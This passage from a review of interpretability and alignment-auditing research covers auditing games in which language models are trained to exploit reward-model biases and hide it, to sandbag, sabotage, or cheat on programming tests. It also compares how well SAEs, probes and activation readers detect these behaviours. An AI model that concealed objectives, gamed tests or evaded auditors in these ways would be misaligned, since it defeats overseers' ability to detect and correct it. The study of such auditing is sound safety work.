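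The missing control groups may not fully explain the difference, because the controlled studies also used different tasks. Participants in those studies estimated a price or made judgements about particular images, whereas Ribeiro and colleagues asked students directly how the classifier worked. A person may know that a model confuses cars with buses and still misjudge what it will do with a particular photograph. Scoring only such judgements can therefore miss some of what people learned from an explanation.

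These studies don't show a simple link between expertise and success at debugging. Professional data scientists missed three quarters of the planted data faults, while crowd workers, who could use their everyday knowledge of what words mean, improved a text classifier in minutes. The practitioners who debugged the bird model knew little about birds, and some had trouble judging from a heat map whether the model was using the right features.

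Hints helped more consistently. People found hidden bugs in the bird model after a hint, and a warning about the apartment's layout helped people correct its price whether or not they saw the formula. In each case, the hint came from a researcher who already knew about the fault, and an engineer facing an unknown bug has no such help. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that a second model could flag unusual inputs automatically, and that people could make their own prediction before seeing the model's. Neither idea requires anyone to know about the bug in advance, but a detector of unusual inputs would not help with a cue as common as a hospital tag that appears on most of the images.

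## Auditing games on language models

In an auditing game, researchers train a hidden behaviour into a language model, and auditors who don't know what it is try to discover it. Because the researchers know the behaviour, they can check the auditors' answers. When the auditors are AI agents, researchers can also repeat the same investigation many times with and without a tool, a comparison most of the user studies lacked.

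### A model trained to exploit its graders

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) set up the best-known game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. It builds on a common step in training chatbots. People can't rate every answer a chatbot gives during training, so developers train a second network, called a reward model, to predict how people would rate the answers. They then train the chatbot to score well with the reward model. If the reward model gives higher scores to recipes that include chocolate, the chatbot can raise its score by adding chocolate to every recipe.

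Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who reused the game in 2026, describe how the model acquired its hidden objective. Its early training text included invented documents about a nonexistent research paper, supposedly by a group at the University of Oxford. According to these documents, all reward models share 52 biases. Some are harmless, like the one about chocolate, but others could hurt people, such as giving lower scores to advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and hide that it was doing so.

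To win, an auditor has to find the objective behind these behaviours, which is to do whatever the model expects reward models to score highly. Finding a single behaviour, such as the chocolate, is not enough.

Three of the four human teams that played the game found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Some auditors inspected SAE features, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that success in earlier work depended crucially on access to the training data. Similarly, the Google DeepMind team thinks some winning solutions amounted to a search for suspicious documents. Four teams are also too few to show what SAEs added, and a team that has learned the answer can't play again with different tools. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 19% to 99%.

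### AI agents as auditors

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes a way round this problem. The company built AI agents that play the game alone and start afresh each time. The investigator agent could chat with the model, analyse its training data and use interpretability tools. In one investigation, an interpretability tool led the agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, which it then confirmed with a test.

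The investigator won 13% of its games under what Anthropic calls realistic conditions. It tended to fixate on its early ideas, so the researchers ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the rate to 42%. Even without pooling, ten independent runs with a 13% chance of success each will include at least one success 75% of the time, but somebody still has to recognise which report is right.

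Both figures may be too high, because Anthropic used the same game to develop the agent and to test it. The company also warns that its agents sometimes fail in ways people would not, such as by losing track of a long investigation. A tool that doesn't help an agent might therefore still help a person.

Anthropic found that interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were key to winning. But the SAE helped only if its own training data included the invented Oxford documents. Agents in that study failed with an SAE trained on other text, according to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. The SAE may therefore have been a complicated way to search for the documents. An engineer needs the model's training data to train such an SAE, and could search that data directly instead. Anthropic adds that real misalignment might come from extremely rare data, or from no specific data at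 all.

### AuditBench

One game can't show whether a tool works on other hidden behaviours, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models to audit, covering 14 behaviours. They started from Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model. The behaviours include flattering users, favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy, and giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

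The team planted each behaviour by training some models on 6,000 conversations, half of which showed the behaviour, and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it. Many of the models produced confessions when asked. In tests that the team describes in a blog post, about 9% of prompts drew confessions from the conversation-trained models, and about 51% did from the document-trained models.

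Each model therefore went through one of two kinds of concealment training. The weaker kind used conversations after the team had removed the confessions. The stronger kind also used the original confessions as examples of what to avoid, and it cut the confession rates to about 1% and 2%. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two kinds of concealment training produced 56 models.

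The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always converse normally with the model under investigation, and in most settings it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), it had to submit ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them was right. The team ran 16 investigations of each model in each tool setting, for a total of 896 per tool setting.

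Allowing ten guesses makes the game easier than real debugging, because the agent isn't penalized for nine wrong guesses, while an engineer would have to look into all ten. The comparison between tools is still fair, because the agent had ten guesses in every setting.

Some of the extra tools were black-box tools, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. Three of these change how the agent prompts the model. The team also tested improved versions of the three, in which a helper model writes many varied prompts, collects the responses and passes everything to the agent. Another black-box tool gave the agent results from Petri, an automated tester that holds conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The white-box tools, which read or change a model's internals, included SAEs, activation oracles and steering, which adds a chosen pattern to the activations in order to change the answers.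 Overall success rates included:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Three prompting tools, used by the agent alone | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same three with a helper model | 51.6%, 53.2% and 58.0% |
| Results from Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

White-box tools helped most with models that had learned the behaviour from documents and had received the weaker concealment training. On these models, the success rate was 40.2% with chat alone, an average of 46.9% with a white-box tool, and 86.6% with the best prompting tool.

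On the conversation-trained models with weaker concealment training, white-box tools changed the success rate by less than one point on average. With stronger concealment training, they lowered it by 3.5 points on document-trained models and 3.8 on conversation-trained ones. On the conversation-trained models with stronger concealment training, no tool, including the prompting tools, raised success by more than 2.1 points, and 9 of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone.

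Explanation methods had some real successes that the averages don't show. One behaviour was scepticism towards AI regulation, which the model showed only when discussing specific laws. In the document-trained version with weaker concealment training, the agent found it in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an SAE. The SAE clearly helped the agent form a hypothesis by showing active features related to AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy until the bias appeared. But the agent also found the bias in 14 of 16 runs with activation oracles and in 15 of 16 with each of two prompting tools, so it didn't need an SAE or any other white-box tool.

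No white-box tool helped with the model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. A prompting tool with a helper model succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. It worked because the model produced messages from imaginary users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies. The SAE and the activation oracle read activations from 50 generic prompts, which may never have triggered a behaviour that depends on who is asking.

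Black-box methods do not always work well. The 2025 paper *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* reports that black-box access was not enough to identify models that were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. Prompting may work less well when the hidden behaviour is a missing ability than when it is one a model can be led to show.

### Evidence that the agent could not use

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the agent. They ran it on fixed prompts and had a language model judge whether the output revealed the hidden behaviour or at least pointed to the right subject. Some tools that did well on this test failed to help the agent, which the team calls the tool-to-agent gap.

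One reason was that the agent underused its tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered one particular prompting tool, the agent never called it. An agent operating the basic version of that tool found certain behaviours in document-trained models in only about 15% of runs. The version with a helper model revealed them reliably, because the helper did work that the agent could have done itself.

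Other tools distracted the agent. Agents with Petri's results noticed that a model agreed with users' mistakes in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for agents with only chat, but they found a concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with only chat, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have.

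Agents often failed to reach the right hypothesis even when they had a relevant clue. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only passed the given tests. The SAE showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was close to the answer, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never checked for the cheating. Agents could also misread black-box evidence. Another model became more and more enthusiastic during a conversation, and Petri's summaries described exactly that, but agents took it for sycophancy.

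These failures resemble those of the data scientists who saw a suspicious spike at age 38 and explained it away. A stronger agent than Claude Haiku 4.5 might do better, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap may narrow as agents improve. Until then, testing a tool's output by itself is a poor way to predict whether the tool will help anyone.

### A real bug in the test models

While building AuditBench, the team also found a bug that nobody had planted. It used a language model to scan 11,060 transcripts of the agent's investigations for such bugs. Some models finished their answer and then wrote the user's next message as well. This happened in 20.3% of the transcripts, almost always in models with the stronger concealment training.

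The cause was an error in the data for that training. On average, 11.2% of the examples had a user's message where the model's answer should have been. The team corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. In the worst affected model, the share of responses flagged for this fault fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the remaining cases were false alarms.

The team found this previously unknown bug by systematically reading outputs. Its cause was confirmed, and the repair worked. Some of the transcripts came from investigations with white-box tools, but the fault was obvious from the text.

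### Natural language autoencoders in the first game

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the game about reward models to test NLAs, which describe activations in short paragraphs. They asked whether an auditor could find the hidden motive without the training data. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it had no knowledge of the original paper. They gave it different combinations of conversation with the target model, an SAE, an NLA and a search engine for the training data. Both the SAE and the NLA were trained on generic text that did not include the Oxford documents.

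In a typical successful run, the agent asked for a recipe, saw chocolate in the answer and ran the NLA on that answer. Some of the resulting descriptions linked the behaviour to "known reward model biases", which helped the agent connect the chocolate with its hidden cause.

Without access to the training data, agents won 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and under 3% with other interpretability tools. SAEs did not reliably help in any setting. They had features for individual biases, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not for the general idea of reward model bias.

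NLAs still raised the success rate when agents could search all of the training data. But when they could search only the early training text, which contained the Oxford documents, the search engine worked well by itself and the NLA added nothing. Agents often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost at once. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the NLA as almost a distraction from this strategy.

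Agents with only the early text also did better than agents with all the data. The agents seemed to assume that misalignment came from the later stages of training, so they mostly searched the data from those stages when they had it. Part of the NLA's benefit in this case may have come from compensating for a poor search strategy.

The 12% to 15% success rate is a real improvement on a hard task, but at least 85% of attempts still failed. NLAs also didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that agents found. The researchers trained the NLA on a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier research had located a feature for reward model bias. NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned specific biases but never reward models. An engineer who didn't already know about the hidden motive would have had no particular reason to choose the earlier layer.

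The team started from Anthropic's earlier grading rules and added a clause that gave credit for evidence from the model's internals, because the old rules had undervalued it. This seems reasonable, since an auditor without training data has little other proof to offer, but it favours a tool that reads internals. To check the grader, two of the researchers marked 22 reports by hand and adjusted the rules until the grader agreed with them, then kept the rules fixed for all the runs.

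### Are planted behaviours too easy to read?

A serious objection to auditing games is that planting a behaviour may leave marks in a model that a real fault would not. Developers train a model on a vast range of text, while researchers who plant a behaviour usually train it further, for a short time, on a single subject. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*.

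They collected 33 models with planted behaviours, such as false beliefs about baking cakes or a habit of giving risky financial advice. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 random web texts and computed the average difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens:

δ = average of ( h(after training) − h(before training) ).

When the team translated δ into words, between 20% and 80% of the top words were relevant to the planted behaviour, even though the web texts were not chosen to relate to it. For the cake model, the top words included "Culinary". The team also added δ to the model's activations while it wrote. When they did this with a model that had a planted love of cats and asked it for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about "cozy cat coffee".

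An agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5 used these results and up to five exchanges with the models to infer what each one had learned. It identified the general subject for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for an agent that had 50 exchanges but no access to activations. It got most of the details right for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the other agent.

Minder and colleagues think this is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can reduce its error by representing cakes whatever the text is about. To test this, they removed the direction δ from the activations. The models got worse at predicting the cake documents and similar training data. On ordinary text, two of the three models they tested improved, as one would expect if the constant signal had been hurting their predictions.

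Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few or no traces. A white-box tool that succeeds on a planted behaviour may therefore be detecting the narrow training, and might fail on a fault that arose during normal development. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports a similar result for the weights of AuditBench models, where keeping only the strongest direction of change in each weight matrix isolated the planted behaviours.

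The objection also applies to black-box tools. The best prompting tool in AuditBench worked especially well on document-trained models, probably because it led them to produce text like their training documents. A model whose fault came from ordinary training might not produce such revealing text.

### The same behaviour, trained in different ways

Minder and colleagues suggested mixing unrelated text into the training data. In their tests, adding one unrelated example for every ten about the planted subject greatly reduced the traces, and their agents mostly failed when the amounts were equal. However, one of the three models also learned the false facts less well, which may account for part of the effect.

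Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *The Model Organism Lottery*. A "model organism" is a model with a planted behaviour. They planted three harmless behaviours in two small language models: false beliefs about cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods for each behaviour, adjusted so that nearly all the versions showed it about equally often. They then tried to identify the behaviours with activation oracles, steering and two tools that translate activations into words. They left SAEs out of the main results because they gave little valid signal.

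The training method greatly affected how often auditors identified the behaviour, even when the behaviour was equally strong. The most realistic method built the behaviour into one of the original developers' stages for teaching the model to prefer better answers. Auditors using activation oracles identified the behaviour in an average of 10.8% of attempts on models trained this way, compared with 41.1% for all the directly trained models together.

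The team made another 96 models by distillation, in which a new model is trained on the answers of one that already has the behaviour. Auditors with activation oracles succeeded only 16.3% of the time on these. This may be because the new models were trained on ordinary answers, not on the unnatural text that planted the behaviour in the original model.

Mixing in unrelated data did not reliably solve the problem. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, it clearly lowered the success rate twice, raised it twice and made little difference four times. The ranking of training methods also changed between behaviours and between the two language models, so no simple correction can turn a score from one kind of planted model into an estimate for real faults.

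The models in this study had only about a billion weights, and their behaviours were harmless, so larger models with dangerous behaviours might give different results. The tools did best when they could compare a model with its earlier version, but Szablewski and colleagues point out that many advanced models have no natural version to compare with.

Planting a behaviour can also make tools look worse than they are. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) showed in *How to train your model organism* that narrow training often damages a model's other abilities. One set of models had learned to decide whether to buy a car and to answer only yes or no. When asked to explain its decision, one of these models gave no reason, which puts anyone who investigates by conversation at an unfair disadvantage.

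The team retrained 80 of these models with a gentler method that kept more of their original abilities. One of the tools that translate activations into words improved most on the models that had regained the most general knowledge and conversational skill. This is a correlation, and the team does not claim that the loss of abilities caused the tool's poor readings.

Wang and colleagues then built 163 models with biases in medical reasoning, such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients or more aggressive treatment for young ones. All three white-box tools they tried helped an auditing agent on the models with the racial bias. On those with the age bias, steering towards honesty lowered the agent's average score by 0.21 on a five-point scale. Auditing without white-box tools worked best when the models mentioned the bias in their written reasoning. Explanation methods can add less in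 such cases because the bias is already visible in the text.

### The case for planted behaviours

Defenders of auditing games reply that researchers know the right answer only when the behaviour was planted. If auditors report three faults in an ordinary model, nobody can say how many they missed. Anthropic makes this argument for its agents but admits that artificial behaviours may not represent real ones. Minder and colleagues also remain optimistic about planted behaviours, as long as researchers make the tests harder and more realistic.

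The most practical reply is to test tools on many kinds of models with planted behaviours. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on models trained in several ways, including distillation, and matching how strongly the models show the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues reason that nobody knows which training method produces faults most like those of future models, so a tool deserves trust only if it works across many methods. No white-box tool in AuditBench met that standard.

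Unrealistic models can also bias comparisons between tools. The traces that Minder and colleagues found are visible mainly in the activations, so they favour white-box tools and can exaggerate uplift. This makes the disappointing results in AuditBench more convincing than the encouraging ones, since white-box tools added little there even on models whose training probably made them easier to read. Damage from the training could also explain the disappointing results, but probably only to a small extent. Sheshadri and colleagues checked three of the models and found that the models had kept an average of 95.4% of the original model's ability to follow instructions.

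Most of these games also leave out models without planted faults. Every model in AuditBench has one, so an agent isn't penalized for suspecting every model. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included harmless models. A person working with an auditing agent identified three models that Anthropic researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and did not flag two harmless ones. None of the three saboteurs had learned to hide the sabotage, and five models are too few to estimate a false alarm rate. The study also tested Anthropic's whole auditing process, so it doesn't show how much any explanation method contributed.

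## Probes, sparse autoencoders and activation readers against simpler methods

Auditing games don't show whether a tool that finds a planted behaviour would also find a fault that arose in normal training. Researchers can avoid this problem by testing the tool on an ordinary model against the simplest method that could do the same task. Since 2025, several teams have tested SAEs and activation readers this way, usually against a probe or an agent that read only the conversation.

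### How a probe works

To train a probe, an engineer needs some examples that have a property and some that lack it. Suppose she wants to detect users who ask a chatbot for help with something harmful. She collects harmful and harmless requests, runs the model on each one and records its activations h at one layer, often at the last token. A linear probe then computes

p = σ( w · h + b ),

where σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and p is the estimated probability that the request is harmful. Training adjusts only the probe's own weights, w and b, until p is close to 1 for the harmful requests and close to 0 for the others. The engineer then measures the probe's accuracy on new requests.

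High accuracy shows that the probe can recover the property from the activations, but the probe may have learned much of the task in its own training. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains that when labelling words by part of speech, such as noun or verb, a probe can memorise that "walk" is a verb. It would then score well even if the model had learned nothing about grammar.

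Hewitt and Liang proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). In a control task, the researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "walk" might be an adverb wherever it appears, and trains the same kind of probe on these labels. The model cannot have learned random labels, so the probe can succeed only by memorising them. Selectivity is the difference between the two results:

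selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

Suppose one probe scores 97% on the real task and 92% on the control task, while another scores 96% and 71%. Their selectivities, the differences between the two scores, are 5 and 25 points. The second probe is better evidence about the model, despite its slightly lower accuracy. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks at labelling parts of speech, with similar accuracy.

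Selectivity depends on the choice of control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task gives "love" the same label everywhere, even though it can be a noun or a verb in real text. The control may therefore be a fairly trivial task that hardly resembles language.

Even a highly selective probe does not show that the model uses the information it detects. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) included experiments on artificial data in which a property was random noise and so could not help the model with its task. Probes still recovered the property well above chance. Models with less capacity were less likely to store such irrelevant information.

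To find out whether a model uses a property, researchers have to remove it from the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), a review, describes an experiment that did this with properties such as part of speech. Removing some properties that a probe could decode accurately had little effect on the model's performance.

### Why probes seldom discover bugs

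A probe needs labelled examples, so somebody has to name the fault before training the probe. To train one to detect the hospital tag, the engineer would have to sort X-rays into those with a tag and those without. By then she already suspects the tag, and she would learn more from a counterfactual experiment than from a probe.

Probes are more useful for confirming that a model represents a suspected cue, or for monitoring a known problem. Once an engineer has a good probe for harmful requests, she can run it on every conversation with very little extra computation, because the model already computes the activations.

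A probe can also have bugs of its own. If all the harmful training examples end in a full stop and the harmless ones do not, the probe may learn to detect full stops. Researchers hoped SAEs would help, because a probe built from a few sensible features might ignore such coincidences.

### Harmful requests at Google DeepMind

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested this idea in early 2025 on Gemma 2 9B, an openly available Google language model. They took harmful requests from the HarmBench dataset and harmless ones from Alpaca. To make the task harder, they added jailbreaks to some harmful requests and made some harmful-looking requests innocent, for example by asking only how many words the text contained.

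The team trained the probes on 4,046 examples and validated them on 1,014. Another 3,850 examples came from different datasets and used jailbreaks and rewordings that were not in the training data. The team scored the probes by AUROC, another name for AUC.

The plain linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar data. A probe based on a single SAE feature did much worse and could not fit the training examples. Probes that combined about 20 features did well on familiar data but clearly worse on the unfamiliar set, the opposite of what the team had expected. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

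Part of the reason is that SAEs lose information when they rebuild an activation from its features. When Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on the rebuilt activations, AUROC fell by 0.002 on familiar test data and by 0.048 on the unfamiliar set. They also suggest that "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or that the SAE may represent accidental patterns just as well as the real signal.

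The linear probe was almost perfect, so an SAE could have matched it but not beaten it by much. A harder task would have given SAEs a fairer chance to show an advantage.

### One hundred and thirteen tasks

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested SAEs on many more tasks, using 113 datasets. Each task was to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player, whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. Most of the experiments used Gemma 2 9B, and the team repeated the main ones on a Llama model. Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both this study and Google DeepMind's, so the studies are not fully independent.

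The researchers tested whether SAE probes would help an engineer who already had good tools. They imagined an engineer with five standard methods, including logistic regression (the plain linear probe) and a small neural network. For each task, they chose the method with the best AUC on validation data and recorded its AUC on separate test data. They then added SAE probes to the choices and repeated the procedure. If SAE probes were useful, the average test AUC should rise.

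| Conditions | What the researchers varied | Effect of SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Nothing; up to 1,024 balanced training examples | Chosen for 14 of 113 tasks; average score fell slightly |
| Little data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful improvement |
| Unequal classes | 5% to 95% of examples positive | No meaningful improvement |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the labels flipped | No better than logistic regression |
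| Unfamiliar inputs | Eight test sets, some translated or reworded | Often worse than logistic regression |

The team compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression in the tests with wrong labels and unfamiliar inputs, because the validation data would have been a poor guide to which method was best.

The label on an SAE feature can suggest that the feature works on more inputs than it does. One feature labeled "mentions of living rooms" detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences, but only 0.64 on French translations of the test sentences. It did not respond to the French phrase at all, so an engineer who trusted the label would have wrongly expected it to detect living rooms in any language.

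The study also shows how much the choice of comparison matters. Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset, using each feature's highest value anywhere in the text. Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When they tried the Anthropic approach on 60 datasets, SAE probes beat the last-token baselines 19.6% of the time, up from 2.2%. Their win rate fell to 8.7% after the team added a baseline that also used the whole text, a probe that learned which tokens to attend to.

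The researchers had wanted SAEs to outperform simpler methods. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they write that they were repeatedly "tricked by promising results for SAEs" until they looked for a stronger baseline. Many published successes might also shrink if researchers put as much work into the simpler method.

### Real faults that SAEs helped to find

Both teams also used SAEs to find bugs that nobody had planted, but these were in the probes' training data, not in Gemma itself.

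At Google DeepMind, Smith and colleagues looked at the sparse autoencoder (SAE) features that best separated harmful requests from harmless ones. One seemed to respond to question marks. The team checked the data and found that the harmless set contained questions, while the harmful examples were all instructions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting questions. They removed this and other formatting differences before running their comparison, so the linear probe's excellent score depended partly on debugging with an SAE.

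Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar fault in a dataset for telling AI-written text from human text. One feature reached an AUC of 0.82, although it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The AI-written texts more often ended in a full stop, and the human ones in a space.

They also found wrong labels in CoLA, a collection of sentences that people had marked as grammatical or ungrammatical. A single feature seemed to detect bad grammar, and many of the sentences on which it disagreed with the labels really were ungrammatical. Three language models then judged 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority disagreed with 25% of the labels. Native speakers had disagreed with 13% in an earlier check, so the models may have been too strict.

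Simpler methods could reveal these faults too. Logistic regression found many of the same mislabelled sentences. When the team ran its AI-text probe on 2.8 million tokens of general text, the probe responded most strongly to punctuation, which would have revealed the fault. An engineer can therefore learn about an unsuspected cue by looking at what her probe responds to, which is an exception to the rule that probes cannot discover anything.

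However, Kantamneni and colleagues tried the simpler methods after they had learned from the SAE what to look for. They showed that an engineer could find the faults with a plain probe, but not that she would have found them without the SAE. Smith and colleagues doubt that they would have noticed the question marks with linear probes alone, though they say reading the data might have worked. A person who read 20 requests from each set would have had a good chance of noticing that only one set contained questions.

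SAEs kept some advantages. On the CoLA sentences with wrong labels, the single SAE feature agreed with the corrected labels considerably more often than logistic regression did. An SAE can also point to many separate cues at once, whereas a plain probe combines everything into one score. Free websites offer labelled features for some models, so finding a relevant feature takes little effort. The labels need checking, though. One feature that identified Italian places with an AUC of 0.989 had the label "names of researchers and scientific authors".

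### The defence of SAEs as tools for discovery

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that most of the negative results come from the wrong kind of task. In two common tests, the researcher names a concept and uses the tool either to detect it (probing) or to make the model write about it (steering). Peng and colleagues cite a 500-concept benchmark on which logistic regression and asking a language model both beat SAEs at detection. Prompting and further training beat SAEs at steering.

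In all of these tasks the concept is known in advance. Peng and colleagues think SAEs are better suited to questions whose answer is an unknown concept, such as what makes people click on a headline. An SAE trained on headlines produces a long list of features, which a probe cannot do, and a researcher can check which features predict clicks. They also suggest using SAEs to find unexpected concepts that bias a model's outputs, or spurious correlations in models that predict health.

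This defence fits the needs of an engineer with an unknown bug, and the question marks are a good example. But the full stops and the wrong labels show that finding an unknown fault doesn't always require an SAE. The headline example is also about finding patterns in data, which is a different task from finding out why a model behaves as it does.

A tool for discovering bugs must also have the right concept among its features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) trained SAEs on artificial data built from known features, and the SAEs recovered only 9% of them. Real activations may be easier or harder for SAEs than this data. If the result holds even roughly for real activations, an engineer who finds nothing suspicious among an SAE's features has learned very little about whether the model has a bug.

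### Finding odd behaviour in real conversations

Detecting harmful requests or grammatical errors differs from debugging, where an engineer usually starts with a strange output and looks for its cause. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built a large test of this task from behaviours that nobody had planted. Their system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), has four steps.

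First, it runs a model on thousands of prompts, with 30 responses to each. About 91% of the prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and the rest mostly involved software tools or special instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 then reads the responses and flags anything unexpected that happens at least 30% of the time. It also writes a yes-or-no question that another model can use to recognise the behaviour in a single response.

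An agent investigates each flagged behaviour with 10 to 15 counterfactual experiments. In each one, it edits the prompt, collects 30 new responses and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. A judge then scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and the researchers keep only high-scoring investigations. Each investigation costs about $2.

In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain an animation script. The script contained a function, randomNum(max, min), which picks a random whole number from 0 to max − 1 and adds min. With the inputs 10 and 2, it returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma's explanation gave the range as 2 to 9, and 26 of 30 responses contained this type of error. When the agent renamed the two inputs "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30.

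The agent's other experiments narrowed down the cause:

| Edit to the prompt | Responses with the error |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Both inputs renamed "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Only "max" renamed | 17% |
| Only "min" renamed | 7% |
| Inputs renamed "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Comment added to explain what the inputs do | 73% |
| Rest of the script removed | 93% |

A pair of names that suggest the limits of a range apparently caused Gemma's error. The surrounding code played no part, and even an explicit comment hardly helped. These findings distinguish between possible explanations without access to the model's internals. They show which part of the prompt triggers the error, but not which training data or weights are responsible.

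Some of the causes are hard to guess. When a user asked Qwen3-8B, a smaller model, to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, it picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses. Its written reasoning attributed the choice to the show's popularity. But the show was listed first, and when the agent moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

### Testing the tools

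Karvonen and colleagues turned the experiments into a test of explanation methods. Each question contains a description of a behaviour, an edit to the prompt, and a claim that the edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out the cases in between. The false claims were plausible because each came from an idea the investigating agent had thought worth testing.

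The researchers also removed claims that had vague causes, relied on edits that changed several things at once, or had results they could not reproduce. For Gemma 3 27B, this left 1,294 of 4,433 claims, and about half of those left were true.

A second agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, then predicted whether each claim was true. In the baseline condition, it saw only the conversation and the claim. In the other conditions, it could also make up to five calls to one tool. With an activation oracle, it chose part of the conversation and asked a question about the activations there. With an NLA, it chose up to 32 tokens per call and received a description of the activation at each one. With an SAE, it received the 15 most active features at each chosen token, with their labels.

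The team scored the agent by AUROC, which here is the chance that it gives a random true claim a higher probability than a random false one. It repeated the test with agents from OpenAI and Google:

| Information available to the agent | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
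| With SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any agent's score, and the NLA and the SAE made Gemini's predictions significantly worse. The researchers then varied how many tool calls Claude got and how many tokens it got per call. In these settings, AUROC changed by between −0.012 and +0.004, and every 95% confidence interval included zero. Even the best result would mean ranking only four more pairs of claims correctly per thousand.

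The team looked for a benefit by rewriting the instructions by hand and by leaving another AI model running overnight to improve the instructions and settings for each tool. It also repeated the test on Qwen3-8B, on a version of that model that reasons in writing before it answers, and on all 4,433 claims without the filters. The tools still gave no benefit. Several of the researchers had helped to develop activation oracles or NLAs, so they had no obvious reason to want this result.

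### Why the tools did not help

Each tool changed the agent's yes-or-no answer on 8% to 16% of the claims, mostly towards predicting that the edit would make no difference. With the NLA, the agent's accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true claims.

In one example where the NLA helped, Gemma had wrongly explained a strange piece of code as a trick to "prevent compiler optimizations". The code was a by-product of software that reconstructs a program's source code. The agent had to predict whether Gemma would make the same mistake if it saw the snippet by itself. At first the agent thought the surrounding code had caused the mistake, so it put the probability at 0.25. The NLA descriptions mentioned compiler optimisation at every relevant token and never the reconstruction software, which suggested that Gemma had memorised a false association. The agent raised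 its estimate to 0.72, and Gemma did repeat the mistake.

In another example, a user asked what goals people set on Twitch, a video streaming site, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc" that the user had never mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt. The agent was leaning towards this explanation until it read NLA descriptions about famous streamers. Because xqc is a famous streamer, the agent switched to the wrong answer, that Gemma had come up with the name itself.

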